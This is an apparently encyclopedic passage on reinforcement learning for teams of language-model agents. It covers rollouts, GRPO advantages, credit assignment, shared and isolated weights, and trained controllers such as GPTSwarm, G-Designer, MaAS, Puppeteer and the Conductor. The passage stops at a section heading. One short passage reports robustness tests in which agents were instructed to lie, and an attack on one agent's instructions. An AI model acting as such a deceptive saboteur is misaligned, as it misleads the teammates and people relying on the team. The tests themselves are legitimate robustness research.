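# Reinforcement learning for teams of language models: training a controller, some of the agents, or all of them

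## How a team of language models is trained, and whose weights change

A team of language models is a set of models, or copies of one model, that work on a single task under different instructions. Each member, called an *agent*, has its own context and does part of the task. An agent's *role* is its job in the team, such as planner or checker, and the *workflow* fixes the order in which the agents run and what each sees of the others' outputs. The first such teams relied on hand-written prompts, and their models had usually learned to answer alone. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* that a model trained this way to write answers never adapts to the model that checks them.

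Reinforcement learning (RL) can supply that adaptation. Engineers run the team many times, score the results, and adjust weights to make outputs that came with good scores more likely. They can adjust the weights of a separate component that directs the agents, of some of the agents, or of all of them. Most of this work is recent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 51 methods, industrial systems and surveys, nearly all from the 18 months ending in spring 2026.

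### One rollout, from task to reward

For example, a team with a planner, a solver and a checker might have to work out how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 make n² + n divisible by 6. The correct answer is 66.

The planner reads the problem and writes that n² + n equals n(n + 1), which is always even, so only divisibility by 3 matters. Its plan tells the solver to sort the numbers by their remainder when divided by 3. The solver reads the problem and the plan but answers 33, because it counts only the multiples of 3 and misses the numbers one less than a multiple of 3. The checker tries n = 2, gets 4 + 2 = 6, and sends the answer back. The solver then answers 66, and the checker accepts. A small program compares 66 with the stored answer and gives the run a score of 1. A wrong final answer would have scored 0.

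One complete run of this kind, recorded for training, is a *rollout*, and its score is the *team reward*. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, write a rollout as a list

$$\tau=\{(s_1,a_1,k_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T,k_T)\}$$

where $s_t$ is the text available at step $t$, $a_t$ is the output, and $k_t$ is the agent that produced it. The run above has five steps, and $k$ reads planner, solver, checker, solver, checker. The reward $R$ is one number for the whole list. Nothing in it records that the second output was a mistake or that the third one caught it. Working out how much each agent or output contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*.

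### From a score to a change in weights

A *policy* is the trainable model that turns what an agent sees into a probability for each possible output, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with $\theta$ for the weights. Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The scoring program offers no slope to follow, since it only returns 1 or 0, but the policy gradient theorem gets around this. In the form that Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MARFT*, give it,

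$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes output $a_t$ more likely. The factor $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move the weights, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, $\Psi_t$ is the reward that followed the output. The resulting gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy, so practitioners subtract a *baseline*, which is an estimate of the expected reward. The difference is called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better than the baseline a rollout or output scored. The update makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

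Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method for language models, gets its baseline from a second trained network called a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing bill that implies, and it has to predict a value at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the critic. It runs the same task several times and uses the other runs as the yardstick. For $N$ rollouts with team rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$,

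$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1N\sum_{i}R_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_{i}(R_i-\mu)^2.$$

Suppose the example team attempts the problem four times:

| Rollout | Planner | Solver | Checker | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right method | 33, then 66 | rejects 33, accepts 66 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | right method | 33 | accepts 33 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | wrong method (count multiples of 6) | 16 | accepts 16 | 0 | −1 |
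| 4 | right method | 66 | accepts 66 | 1 | +1 |

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have mean 0.5. Each lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only one rollout had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success therefore has more influence on the update when it is rare. If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) drops such groups from training.

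The advantage then enters the objective that GRPO maximises. *DeepSeekMath* states it for a single model that writes one output $o_i$ per run:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\Big]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping keeps one batch from moving the model too far. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of +1, raising a token's probability more than 20% above its original value doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference model. Some team methods leave this term out, including the one Zeng and colleagues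 use.

Training a team instead of a single model also requires deciding how to turn a rollout's advantage into a number for each agent. The simplest method is to give every token of every agent in the rollout the same number. Zarov and colleagues train a team of a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists this way, with 16 rollouts per group and no estimate of any agent's contribution. Their clipping rule differs from the one above, but they also use a group-relative advantage. The loss includes only tokens that the policy itself generated, not prompts, tool results or messages from other agents. In the example, the plan's tokens train the planner when it writes them, but add nothing to the loss when they reappear in the solver's prompt.

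In the table, the right method earns +1, −1 and +1 and the wrong one earns −1, so training moves the planner in the right direction, even though the sound plan in rollout 2 was penalized for a later mistake. The checker correctly gets +1 for rejecting 33 and −1 for accepting it. For the solver, a first answer of 33 earns +1 in one rollout and −1 in another, and the two cancel. More rollouts would reduce the noise but would not fully solve this problem. If the checker caught every such mistake, a first answer of 33 would not lower the team reward, so that reward would not train the solver to stop making it.

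Comparing outputs within a group is also harder in a team. GRPO assumes that all outputs in a group answer the same prompt. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that this assumption fails in a team, because each prompt also contains the role's instructions and whatever the other agents have written so far. The four planners saw the same text, but the four solvers saw different plans, and the solver in rollout 3 may have followed a bad plan well. When complete rollouts are sampled in parallel, each output after the first turn is alone in its comparison group. A baseline shared by the whole team can also suit some agents badly when their rewards are distributed differently, causing the instability that Feng and colleagues set out to fix. Other methods assign credit to each agent directly, using difference rewards or Shapley values, which estimate what the team would have scored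 without that agent's contribution.

### Why learning teammates make the problem harder

The standard formal model for a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action. "Partially observable" means that it chooses on the basis of what reaches it, which is usually less than everything. Zhang writes the model as

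$$\mathcal{M}=(\mathcal I,\ \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A_i\},\ P,\ \{\mathcal O_i\},\ \Omega,\ r,\ \gamma).$$

In the example, the symbols stand for the following:

- $\mathcal I$ is the set of agents: planner, solver and checker.
- $\mathcal S$ is the set of possible states. A state includes the problem, everything written so far, and the stored answer that no agent sees.
- $\mathcal A_i$ is the set of texts that agent $i$ can write.
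- $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ is the probability that the state becomes $s'$ after the agents' joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. In a turn-taking workflow all but one of these actions are empty.
- $\mathcal O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ might see, and $\Omega(o_i\mid s,i)$ gives the probability of each of them in state $s$.
- $r$ is the reward that all agents share, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

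The model fits language-model teams imperfectly because its set of agents is fixed. In Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, an *orchestrator* (a language model that plans and delegates the work) can create up to 100 subagents during a run. Zhang therefore lets the set $\mathcal I$ change over time and adds actions that create and remove agents. The original model is enough for a team whose membership is fixed.

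The important feature is that $P$ depends on the joint action. From the planner's position, the solver and the checker are part of the environment. Leaving the checker aside, the value of a plan $p$ is

$$Q(p)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{solver}}(y\mid p)\,R(y),$$

a sum over all the answers $y$ that the solver might give. The solver's policy sits inside the planner's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained solver succeeds 30% of the time after a short plan and 60% after a detailed one. RL will teach the planner to write detailed plans. Meanwhile the solver is training too, and it reaches 80% after short plans but only 70% after detailed ones, because the extra detail now gets in the way of a better method of its own. The lesson the planner learned was right when it learned it and is now wrong, though the problem and the scoring program are the same as before. GRPO's baseline does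 keep up, since it comes from fresh rollouts. The habits already in the planner's weights take longer to undo.

If the solver's weights stay fixed, so do those percentages, and the planner faces an ordinary single-learner problem. This is a major reason to use a *frozen agent*, one that takes part in training runs but whose weights do not change. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot froze Kimi K2.5's subagents and trained only the orchestrator to avoid instability and ambiguity about credit. They contrast this with earlier results from cooperative multi-agent RL, in which agents trained with PPO on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. They also trained their own team of up to nine agents without freezing any of them. Changing teammates therefore make learning harder, but apparently don't always prevent it. Training two agents together also has an advantage,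 because they can adapt to each other.

### Which weights there are to change

RL usually comes after *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model on example prompts paired with good responses and makes each response more likely. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL with one formula, which applies a different multiplier to the gradient of log-probability for each method. For SFT the multiplier is always 1. For GRPO it depends on the advantage, so it can be negative and make an output less likely. GRPO also trains on the model's own outputs instead of a fixed collection. Before starting RL, Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 38,374 examples collected from another model.

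Updating every weight in a model takes a lot of computation and memory, and for a team it can mean storing several complete models. Many experiments therefore use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 64 (the inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$) has about 524,000, or 3% as many. A set of these corrections is called an *adapter*, and several adapters can share one base model. Zeng and colleagues train rank-64 adapters. An agent with a trained adapter counts as a trained agent even though its base model is frozen, because its behaviour changes.

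With a *shared policy*, all roles use one set of trained weights, so planner, solver and checker differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. With *isolated policies*, each role has its own set of weights. Zhao and colleagues cover both cases by mapping $N$ agents to $M$ models, where each model trains on the pooled outputs of the agents assigned to it. When $M=1$, all outputs go into one batch for one update, and when $M=N$, each model learns only from its own agent's outputs. Even with isolated policies, agents in the same role often share weights. When Zeng and colleagues run three solvers in parallel and have a fourth agent combine their answers, the three solvers use a single adapter even in the isolated setting.

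A shared policy gets more data per update, and what one role learns may help another, but the roles may also produce conflicting gradients. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes teams in which averaging these gradients in shared weights made the agents all behave alike, and instead gives each agent separately trained weights on a common frozen base. Zarov and colleagues use one set of weights throughout and rely on context for specialisation. Whether to share weights is a separate choice from which agents to train, except that training the solver while freezing the checker requires keeping an unchanged copy of any shared weights for the checker.

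### Three strategies

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) sorts RL methods for teams by which models' parameters are updated using the reward. The table follows that classification and adds the example team.

| Strategy | What training updates | What stays frozen | Where credit must go | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an external controller | a routing policy, a communication structure or a workflow graph | every agent | to the controller's choices of agents, links and order | a router learns when to call the checker |
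| Train some agents | the weights of one or a few agents, often a leader or a specialist | the other agents | to the trained agents' outputs, apart from what the frozen ones added | the solver learns; planner and checker do not |
| Train all agents | every agent's weights, shared or isolated | no agent | to every agent's outputs over the whole run | all three learn from the same rollouts |

The third strategy, *joint training*, updates all agents from the same team runs, so each agent has to learn while the others are changing. Training only some agents and freezing the rest removes that difficulty, but not the credit problem. If only the solver trains, its wrong first answer in rollout 1 still gets an advantage of +1, because the run succeeded thanks to the frozen checker. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of credit semi-local, because the score comes from the whole team but the gradient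 reaches only the agents in training. With an external controller, no gradient reaches any agent. The controller has far fewer decisions to learn than a model that writes thousands of tokens, though it too usually gets only a late and sparse score.

Training a controller can be hard to distinguish from training some of the agents, because the trained component in either case may be a large language model. Zhang and colleagues count a trained leader or coordinator among the selected agents. For comparing results, it is more useful to classify the component by whether its output becomes part of the solution. An *external controller* decides which agents act, on what and in what order, but none of its output appears in the solution. A trained team member produces part of the solution. An orchestrator that only divides up and assigns the work is therefore a controller, even if it is a large model.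 The distinction affects how to interpret an improvement, because a better controller can only make better use of abilities that the frozen agents already had, whereas a team with a trained solver may score higher simply because the solver has become better at maths.

An orchestrator that also works on the task is hard to classify. The CEO agent in *Avalon-M1* hires specialists and assigns their roles, but it may also work alongside them, and its final message can end the run. Because the system trains every agent, it belongs to the third strategy however the CEO is classified. If the specialists were frozen, a higher score could come from better delegation or from better work by the CEO itself, and the score alone would not be enough to tell which. Such an agent is better described as a *main agent*, which delegates but also does task work, with *subagents* that it calls for single subtasks.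 Training only the main agent counts as training some of the agents. The planner in the example also comes close to mixing the two roles, since "Sort the numbers by remainder" assigns a job to the solver, but "n² + n is always even" is already a step of the proof.

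## Training a controller that selects and connects frozen agents

This strategy trains only an external controller, which can be tiny. In one early system, the controller is a list of probabilities, one for each possible connection between agents. Later controllers are neural networks that take the task as input. All these controllers choose from a fixed set of connections, agents or ready-made designs, whereas a language model used as the controller can also write a plan in words.

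### Learning which connections to keep

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, treat a team as a graph. A connection from one agent to another means that the first agent's output goes into the second one's prompt. One of their six-agent teams had 36 possible connections, and so up to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible graphs. GPTSwarm doesn't search through these. It gives each connection $i$ a probability $\theta_i$ and draws a graph by adding each connection with that probability, skipping any that would close a loop. The team then runs on a task and gets a score. After $M$ such runs, REINFORCE updates the probabilities:

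$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat u(G_m)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(G_m)$$

Here $G_m$ is a sampled graph, $p_\theta(G_m)$ is the probability of drawing it, $\hat u(G_m)$ is its score and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If no connection has to be left out to avoid a loop, the derivative of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $1/\theta_i$ when the graph includes connection $i$ and $-1/(1-\theta_i)$ when it does not.

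For example, the team with a planner, a solver and a checker might have two optional connections. One carries the plan to the solver, and the other carries the solver's answer to the checker. Because loops are not allowed, the checker corrects a wrong answer itself instead of sending it back. Both probabilities start at 0.5, so the derivative is +2 for a connection that is present and −2 for one that is absent. The baseline is a constant 0.4, which Zhuge and colleagues subtract in one of their experiments.

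| Graph | Plan to solver | Answer to checker | Score | Score minus 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | present | present | 1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | present | absent | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | absent | absent | 0 | −0.4 |

For the plan connection, the average is (1.2 + 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6. For the answer connection, it is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probabilities rise to 0.56 and 0.60. Both connections were present in both successes, but the plan connection's probability rises less because it was also present in a failure. Without the baseline, the failures would have added nothing to the sum, and both probabilities would have risen to 0.60.

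Zhuge and colleagues first tested whether this method could exclude saboteurs. They built teams with equal numbers of ordinary agents and agents told to lie, and had them answer questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) by majority vote. After 200 updates, the team had recovered only to roughly the score of one ordinary agent. The ordinary agents all had the same prompt and so could add little to one another's answers. A team of seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1% (± 1.1%).

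Their second test used small crosswords and three agents with different problem-solving methods. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 57.5% after ten updates. Training had also made the graphs denser, so they compared the result with random graphs that had the same average number of connections, which scored 51.0%. The 6.5-point gap is about one standard error, so this is weak evidence that the choice of connections mattered. They also trained and tested on the same 20 puzzles. Adding worked examples to the agents' prompts afterwards raised accuracy to 66.8%. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) also compares prompt optimisation with GPTSwarm, and finds that optimising the prompts improves accuracy more than optimising the graph, which mainly makes a team cheaper to run.

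*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports even less favourable results from a controlled re-test. It ran GPTSwarm and four pruning methods with the same models, prompts and agents on four benchmarks and five starting graphs. As a control, it also pruned each starting graph at random by the same amount. On average, the learned graphs scored 0.77 points below the original teams, and the randomly pruned ones 0.44 below. Much of the 0.77-point drop comes from one case on school maths problems, where GPTSwarm removed a few connections that a chain of agents depended on and accuracy fell by 86.27 points. Over the other 19 combinations of benchmark and starting graph, GPTSwarm still lost about 0.45 points on average. The agents were models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might behave differently.

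### Fitting the team to the task

GPTSwarm ends training with one set of connection probabilities for all tasks, so an easy question may get as much discussion as a hard one. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes the probabilities depend on the question. A small text encoder turns the question and each agent's description into vectors. The question becomes an extra node in the graph, linked to every agent, and a graph neural network updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours. A decoder then computes the probability of each connection from the vectors of the two agents and the question. A final step removes weak connections and keeps the graph close to a simple starting chain. Training again uses a policy gradient, computed from ten sampled graphs at a time.

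With five GPT-4 agents, G-Designer averaged 89.84% on six benchmarks, against 87.32% for GPTSwarm and 82.92% for the plain chain. Removing the question node lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 95.0% to 90.3%, so adapting to the question seems to matter. For one very simple programming task, writing a function that returns the length of a string, the network kept only an algorithm designer and a programmer. G-Designer could also isolate a compromised agent. After an attack on one agent's instructions, MMLU accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 84.2%. But a team wasn't always necessary, since a single-agent prompting method called PHP scored 95.5% on GSM8K, slightly more than G-Designer.

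*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes MaAS, a system that chooses larger building blocks called "operators". Each operator is a complete procedure, such as step-by-step reasoning by one agent, a debate among three, or a majority vote over five answers. The design has up to four layers. At each layer, a controller network scores every operator using the question and the operators it has already picked, then takes the highest-scoring ones until their combined score passes a threshold. One operator ends the process early. On two easy questions, the controller gave this operator probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer.

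Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[U(G;q,a)-\lambda\,C(G;q)\big],$$

where $U$ measures how well design $G$ answers question $q$ (with correct answer $a$), $C$ is its token cost, and $\lambda$ sets the price of tokens. For each question MaAS samples four designs and weights design $k$ in the update by

$$m_k=\frac{p(a\mid q,G_k)}{\sum_i p(a\mid q,G_i)}-\lambda\,\frac{C(G_k;q)}{\sum_i C(G_i;q)}.$$

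Suppose two designs are equally likely to give the right answer, but the second uses three times as many tokens. Their shares of the quality are 0.5 each, and their shares of the cost are 0.25 and 0.75. With $\lambda=0.01$, the largest value in the experiments, their weights are 0.4975 and 0.4925. The difference is small, but it favours the design that uses fewer tokens in every such comparison. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues removed the cost term, the cost per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about half, while accuracy hardly changed (51.8% with the term and 51.2% without it).

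MaAS averaged 83.59% on five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 77.50% alone. MaAS keeps the agents' weights frozen but has a language model criticise and rewrite the operators' prompts, temperature settings and internal structure, so not all of this gain comes from the controller. On MATH, MaAS beat GPT-4o-mini alone by 5.5 points with the rewriting and 1.9 points without it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the gains were 5.8 and 3.1 points.

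### Choosing the next agent at every step

G-Designer and MaAS settle the design before the agents start work. A controller that decides step by step can react to what the agents write. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Puppeteer, in which a central policy picks one agent at a time. The policy receives the task and the state $S_t$, which contains the agents' states and the work so far. The action $a_t$ is the choice of the next agent, and each agent combines a model, a style of reasoning and possibly tools. The chosen agent's output goes into the next state, and the policy chooses again until it picks a terminating agent or the budget runs out. In the running example, the policy would receive the solver's answer of 33 and choose whether to stop or call the checker.

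The reward, calculated backwards from the last step $T$, combines the quality of the result with a charge for computation:

$$R_T=r-\lambda C_T,\qquad R_t=\gamma R_{t+1}-\lambda C_t,\qquad C_t=F\log\!\Big(1+\frac{t}{\varphi}\Big).$$

For tasks with a known answer, $r$ is 1 or 0. For open-ended ones it is a quality score between 0 and 1. $F$ measures the step's computation, in tokens or arithmetic operations, and $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps. The logarithm makes the penalty larger at later steps. With a maximum of four steps, the penalty for the same amount of computation is about three times as large at step four as at step one. The experiments used $\lambda=0.1$ and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99. The controller is again trained with REINFORCE, which multiplies the update for every choice in a run by the run's total reward. An unnecessary call in a successful run therefore becomes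 more likely along with the useful ones, until enough shorter runs succeed without it.

The controller only chooses agents, but its policy starts from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Dang and colleagues tested it with a pool of large models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B, and with a pool of models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard (arithmetic with large numbers), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), SRDD (writing software from a description) and CommonGen-Hard (writing coherent text from unrelated concepts). The scores come from an early and a late phase of the same online training.

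| Agents | Phase | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | early | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.619 | 0.738 | 0.689 |
| Large | late | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.773 |
| Small | early | 0.560 | 0.570 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.627 |
| Small | late | 0.540 | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.632 |

Training the controller improved scores with large agents on all four benchmarks. With small agents, the average gain was close to zero, and scores fell on two benchmarks. But when all the small agents ran on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, the team started lower and improved from 0.507 to 0.615, so teams of small agents can still benefit from training.

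The team's structure also changed as the policy came to select a few "hub" agents repeatedly. The graphs became denser and contained more cycles, in which agents revisited and revised earlier work. Token use fell in almost all settings. With large agents, it fell partly because the policy stopped sooner. With small agents, the number of agents per task stayed about the same, and token use fell mostly because the policy chose agents that used fewer tokens.

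### A separate choice for each agent

A central controller has to evaluate the whole team's communication at once. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision by agent. In each round, every agent is assigned one of six communication actions: work alone, send to everyone, query one agent, collect from everyone, pass the result to the next agent for verification, or debate with a partner. These actions determine who connects to whom, but not what the messages contain. A small network, separate from the language model and with weights shared by all agents, chooses the actions. It combines a graph neural network with a memory of earlier rounds and estimates a value $Q_i$ for each action of agent $i$.

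Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint choices. To avoid evaluating them all, Agent Q-Mix uses QMIX, an older method from multi-agent RL, which estimates the team's value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from the individual values and requires

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value then never lowers the team's. If each agent takes its highest-valued action, together they make the best joint choice according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so comparing 30 individual values is enough to find it. During training, the error in predicting the team reward passes back through the mixing network to each agent's values. The reward is a weighted accuracy score minus a token penalty that reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens.

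The constraint limits what $Q_{\text{tot}}$ can represent. Suppose two agents hold the same useful fact, and the best outcome is for exactly one of them to broadcast it. The first agent should then broadcast only if the second stays silent. No single ranking of the first agent's actions fits both cases, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ cannot represent this situation exactly.

Jiang and colleagues report that Agent Q-Mix had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 20.8% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, while Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks without learned connections, each scored 19.2%. The gain is small, but it came with a recent model on a difficult test.

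### What the reward cannot reach

In all these systems, the reward changes only the choices of the controller. For a controller that picks a graph $G$ before the agents run, the probability of a complete run factors into the choice of graph and the outputs that follow, so

$$\log p(G,\tau)=\log p_\theta(G)+\sum_t\log\pi_{k_t}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is now the text that agent $k_t$ writes after reading $s_t$. The controller's weights $\theta$ appear only in the first term. The frozen agents' outputs affect the score, but their gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. If the checker catches the solver's answer of 33, training makes the connection to the checker more likely, and the solver is just as likely to write 33 next time. QMIX divides credit more finely, but what it divides is still credit for communication actions.

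The controller can therefore do no better than the best arrangement of the existing agents. That arrangement can do much better than the best single agent, since one agent may catch another's mistakes. But if the solver always counts only the multiples of 3 and the checker can't recognise the error, every graph produces a wrong answer. Every score is then 0, so the controller can't learn which connections to prefer. The fix has to come from outside the controller, through a better prompt, a tool, another model or new weights.

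It isn't always obvious whether a model lacks a skill or just isn't using it. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0 on GSM-Hard when it answered directly, while a Puppeteer team in which every agent ran on that model scored 0.48 after training. But Self-Refine, in which one agent repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, scored 0.475 with the same model. The model evidently had much of the ability already, and on this benchmark the trained team had almost no advantage over one agent that revised its work.

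### Collapse onto one agent

A controller can also end up using hardly any of its team. Suppose it chooses between agents A and B, with probability $p$ for A, and that their expected rewards are $V_A$ and $V_B$. If $z$ is the log-odds of choosing A, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(V_A-V_B).$$

A few lucky early runs can push $p$ towards 1 even if B is better. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the expected correction is about 25 times weaker. B then runs only about once in 100 attempts, which provides little evidence that it is better. Forced exploration reduces this risk. Agent Q-Mix, for example, takes some actions at random during training.

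A controller may also collapse to a single agent because doing so earns more reward. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and adding a checker would raise this to 85%. A penalty of 0.08 for using the checker reduces the pair's average reward to 0.77, so the agent working alone does better at 0.80. Puppeteer's cost term pushes the controller in this direction. In one example from Dang and colleagues, two agents communicated at first, but after training a single agent did all the reasoning. They describe the change as more efficient coordination, which is fair if the answers stayed as good, but the system no longer works as a team on such tasks.

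The re-test by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues includes cases of both useful pruning and harmful collapse. On HumanEval, AGP, one of the pruning methods, cut a team from twelve agent calls to one. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 69.6%, well below the 83.2% of an ordinary single agent, so AGP had kept a poor call. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent programming problems, a single agent and a six-agent team with a central hub both scored 50.0%, and AGP removed nearly all of that team's tokens without losing accuracy. Telling these cases apart therefore requires comparing the pruned team with one well-prompted agent.

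### Training cost and transfer

Training a controller is cheap compared with training a language model. Updating a few probabilities or a small network takes little computation, so most of the expense comes from running the frozen team to get scores. Zhuge and colleagues optimised a team for MMLU in 0.9 hours for $5.32. Zhang, Niu and colleagues trained MaAS on 119 MATH problems in 53 minutes for $3.38, and running it on the test problems cost $0.42, compared with $6.76 for a fixed debate among agents. On GSM8K, Zhang, Yue and colleagues report that training took about 270,000 tokens and 0.3 hours for G-Designer, and 5.5 million tokens and 2.1 hours for GPTSwarm. Puppeteer's policy is much larger and needs more hardware. Dang and colleagues trained it on only 200 samples, and suggest that this may have been too few for the tasks where the ratio of performance to cost did not improve.

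A trained controller can often keep working when the models it controls are replaced. Zhuge and colleagues trained a crossword graph with GPT-3.5-Turbo and reused it with GPT-4-Turbo, where it scored 80.0%. The search method Tree of Thoughts, which one of the graph's three agents also used, scored 66.8% with the same model. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned connections from the effect of having three agents. MaAS, trained with GPT-4o-mini, raised the MATH score of a Qwen-2.5 model from 63.8% to 69.4% and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 31.9% to 43.0%, though the rewritten prompts transferred along with the controller. MaAS also transferred between tasks. After training on GSM8K, it scored 51.0% on MATH, compared with 51.8% after training on MATH itself.

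Adding a new agent is harder for some controllers than for others. GPTSwarm's probabilities belong to particular pairs of nodes, so a new agent has no trained connections. MaAS represents operators by their text descriptions, so it can score one it has never used. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues withheld the debate operator during training and added it afterwards, the controller selected it for some questions. They measured how often this happened, but not whether the new operator improved the answers.

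## Training a language model to plan for frozen workers

Besides choosing from a list, a language model used as the controller can invent a role, split a task into subtasks, state which subtasks depend on which, and decide how large a model each subtask needs. The frozen agents that carry out these instructions are usually called *workers* or *executors*. Training treats them as part of the environment.

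The frozen workers' behaviour can still change, because the orchestrator writes part of their prompts. In the running example, a router can only decide whether to call the solver, which still answers 33 as often as before when called. An orchestrator can tell the solver to count both the multiples of 3 and the numbers one less than a multiple of 3, and the solver will then probably answer 66.

### Writing the instructions

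*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple orchestrator of this kind, trained at the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a question and writes three lists of equal length, which contain the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier results that each worker may see. For the running example, it might assign one worker to find which remainders on division by 3 make n(n + 1) a multiple of 3, then give a second worker that answer and assign it to count the numbers with those remainders. A workflow can have up to five steps, and the last worker's output is the final answer.

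The reward is 0 if a program cannot read the lists, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is correct. GRPO compares 64 workflows for the same question. The workers include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models.

Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with other methods that used the same workers, all limited to 4,096 output tokens and minimal reasoning. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks of maths, knowledge, general reasoning and programming. In Mixture-of-Agents, several workers answer and another combines their answers. MasRouter is a trained router that picks from workflows designed by people.

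| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 72.4% | 1,820 | $0.024 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 62.1% | 11,203 | $0.049 |
| MasRouter | 56.9% | 4,970 | $0.013 |

The Conductor used fewer tokens than MasRouter but cost more, presumably because it came to rely on the three most powerful workers. The best worker alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.1%, or 67.6% with five times the token limit. When Nielsen and colleagues let the workers reason at full length, the Conductor's lead over the best single worker on these four benchmarks shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1. Much of its lead in the restricted test may therefore have come from using several steps instead of one when workers had little room to reason in each.

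The wording of the subtasks seems to matter, though. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose workers in the same proportions as the 7-billion one, but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions.

### Planning one milestone at a time

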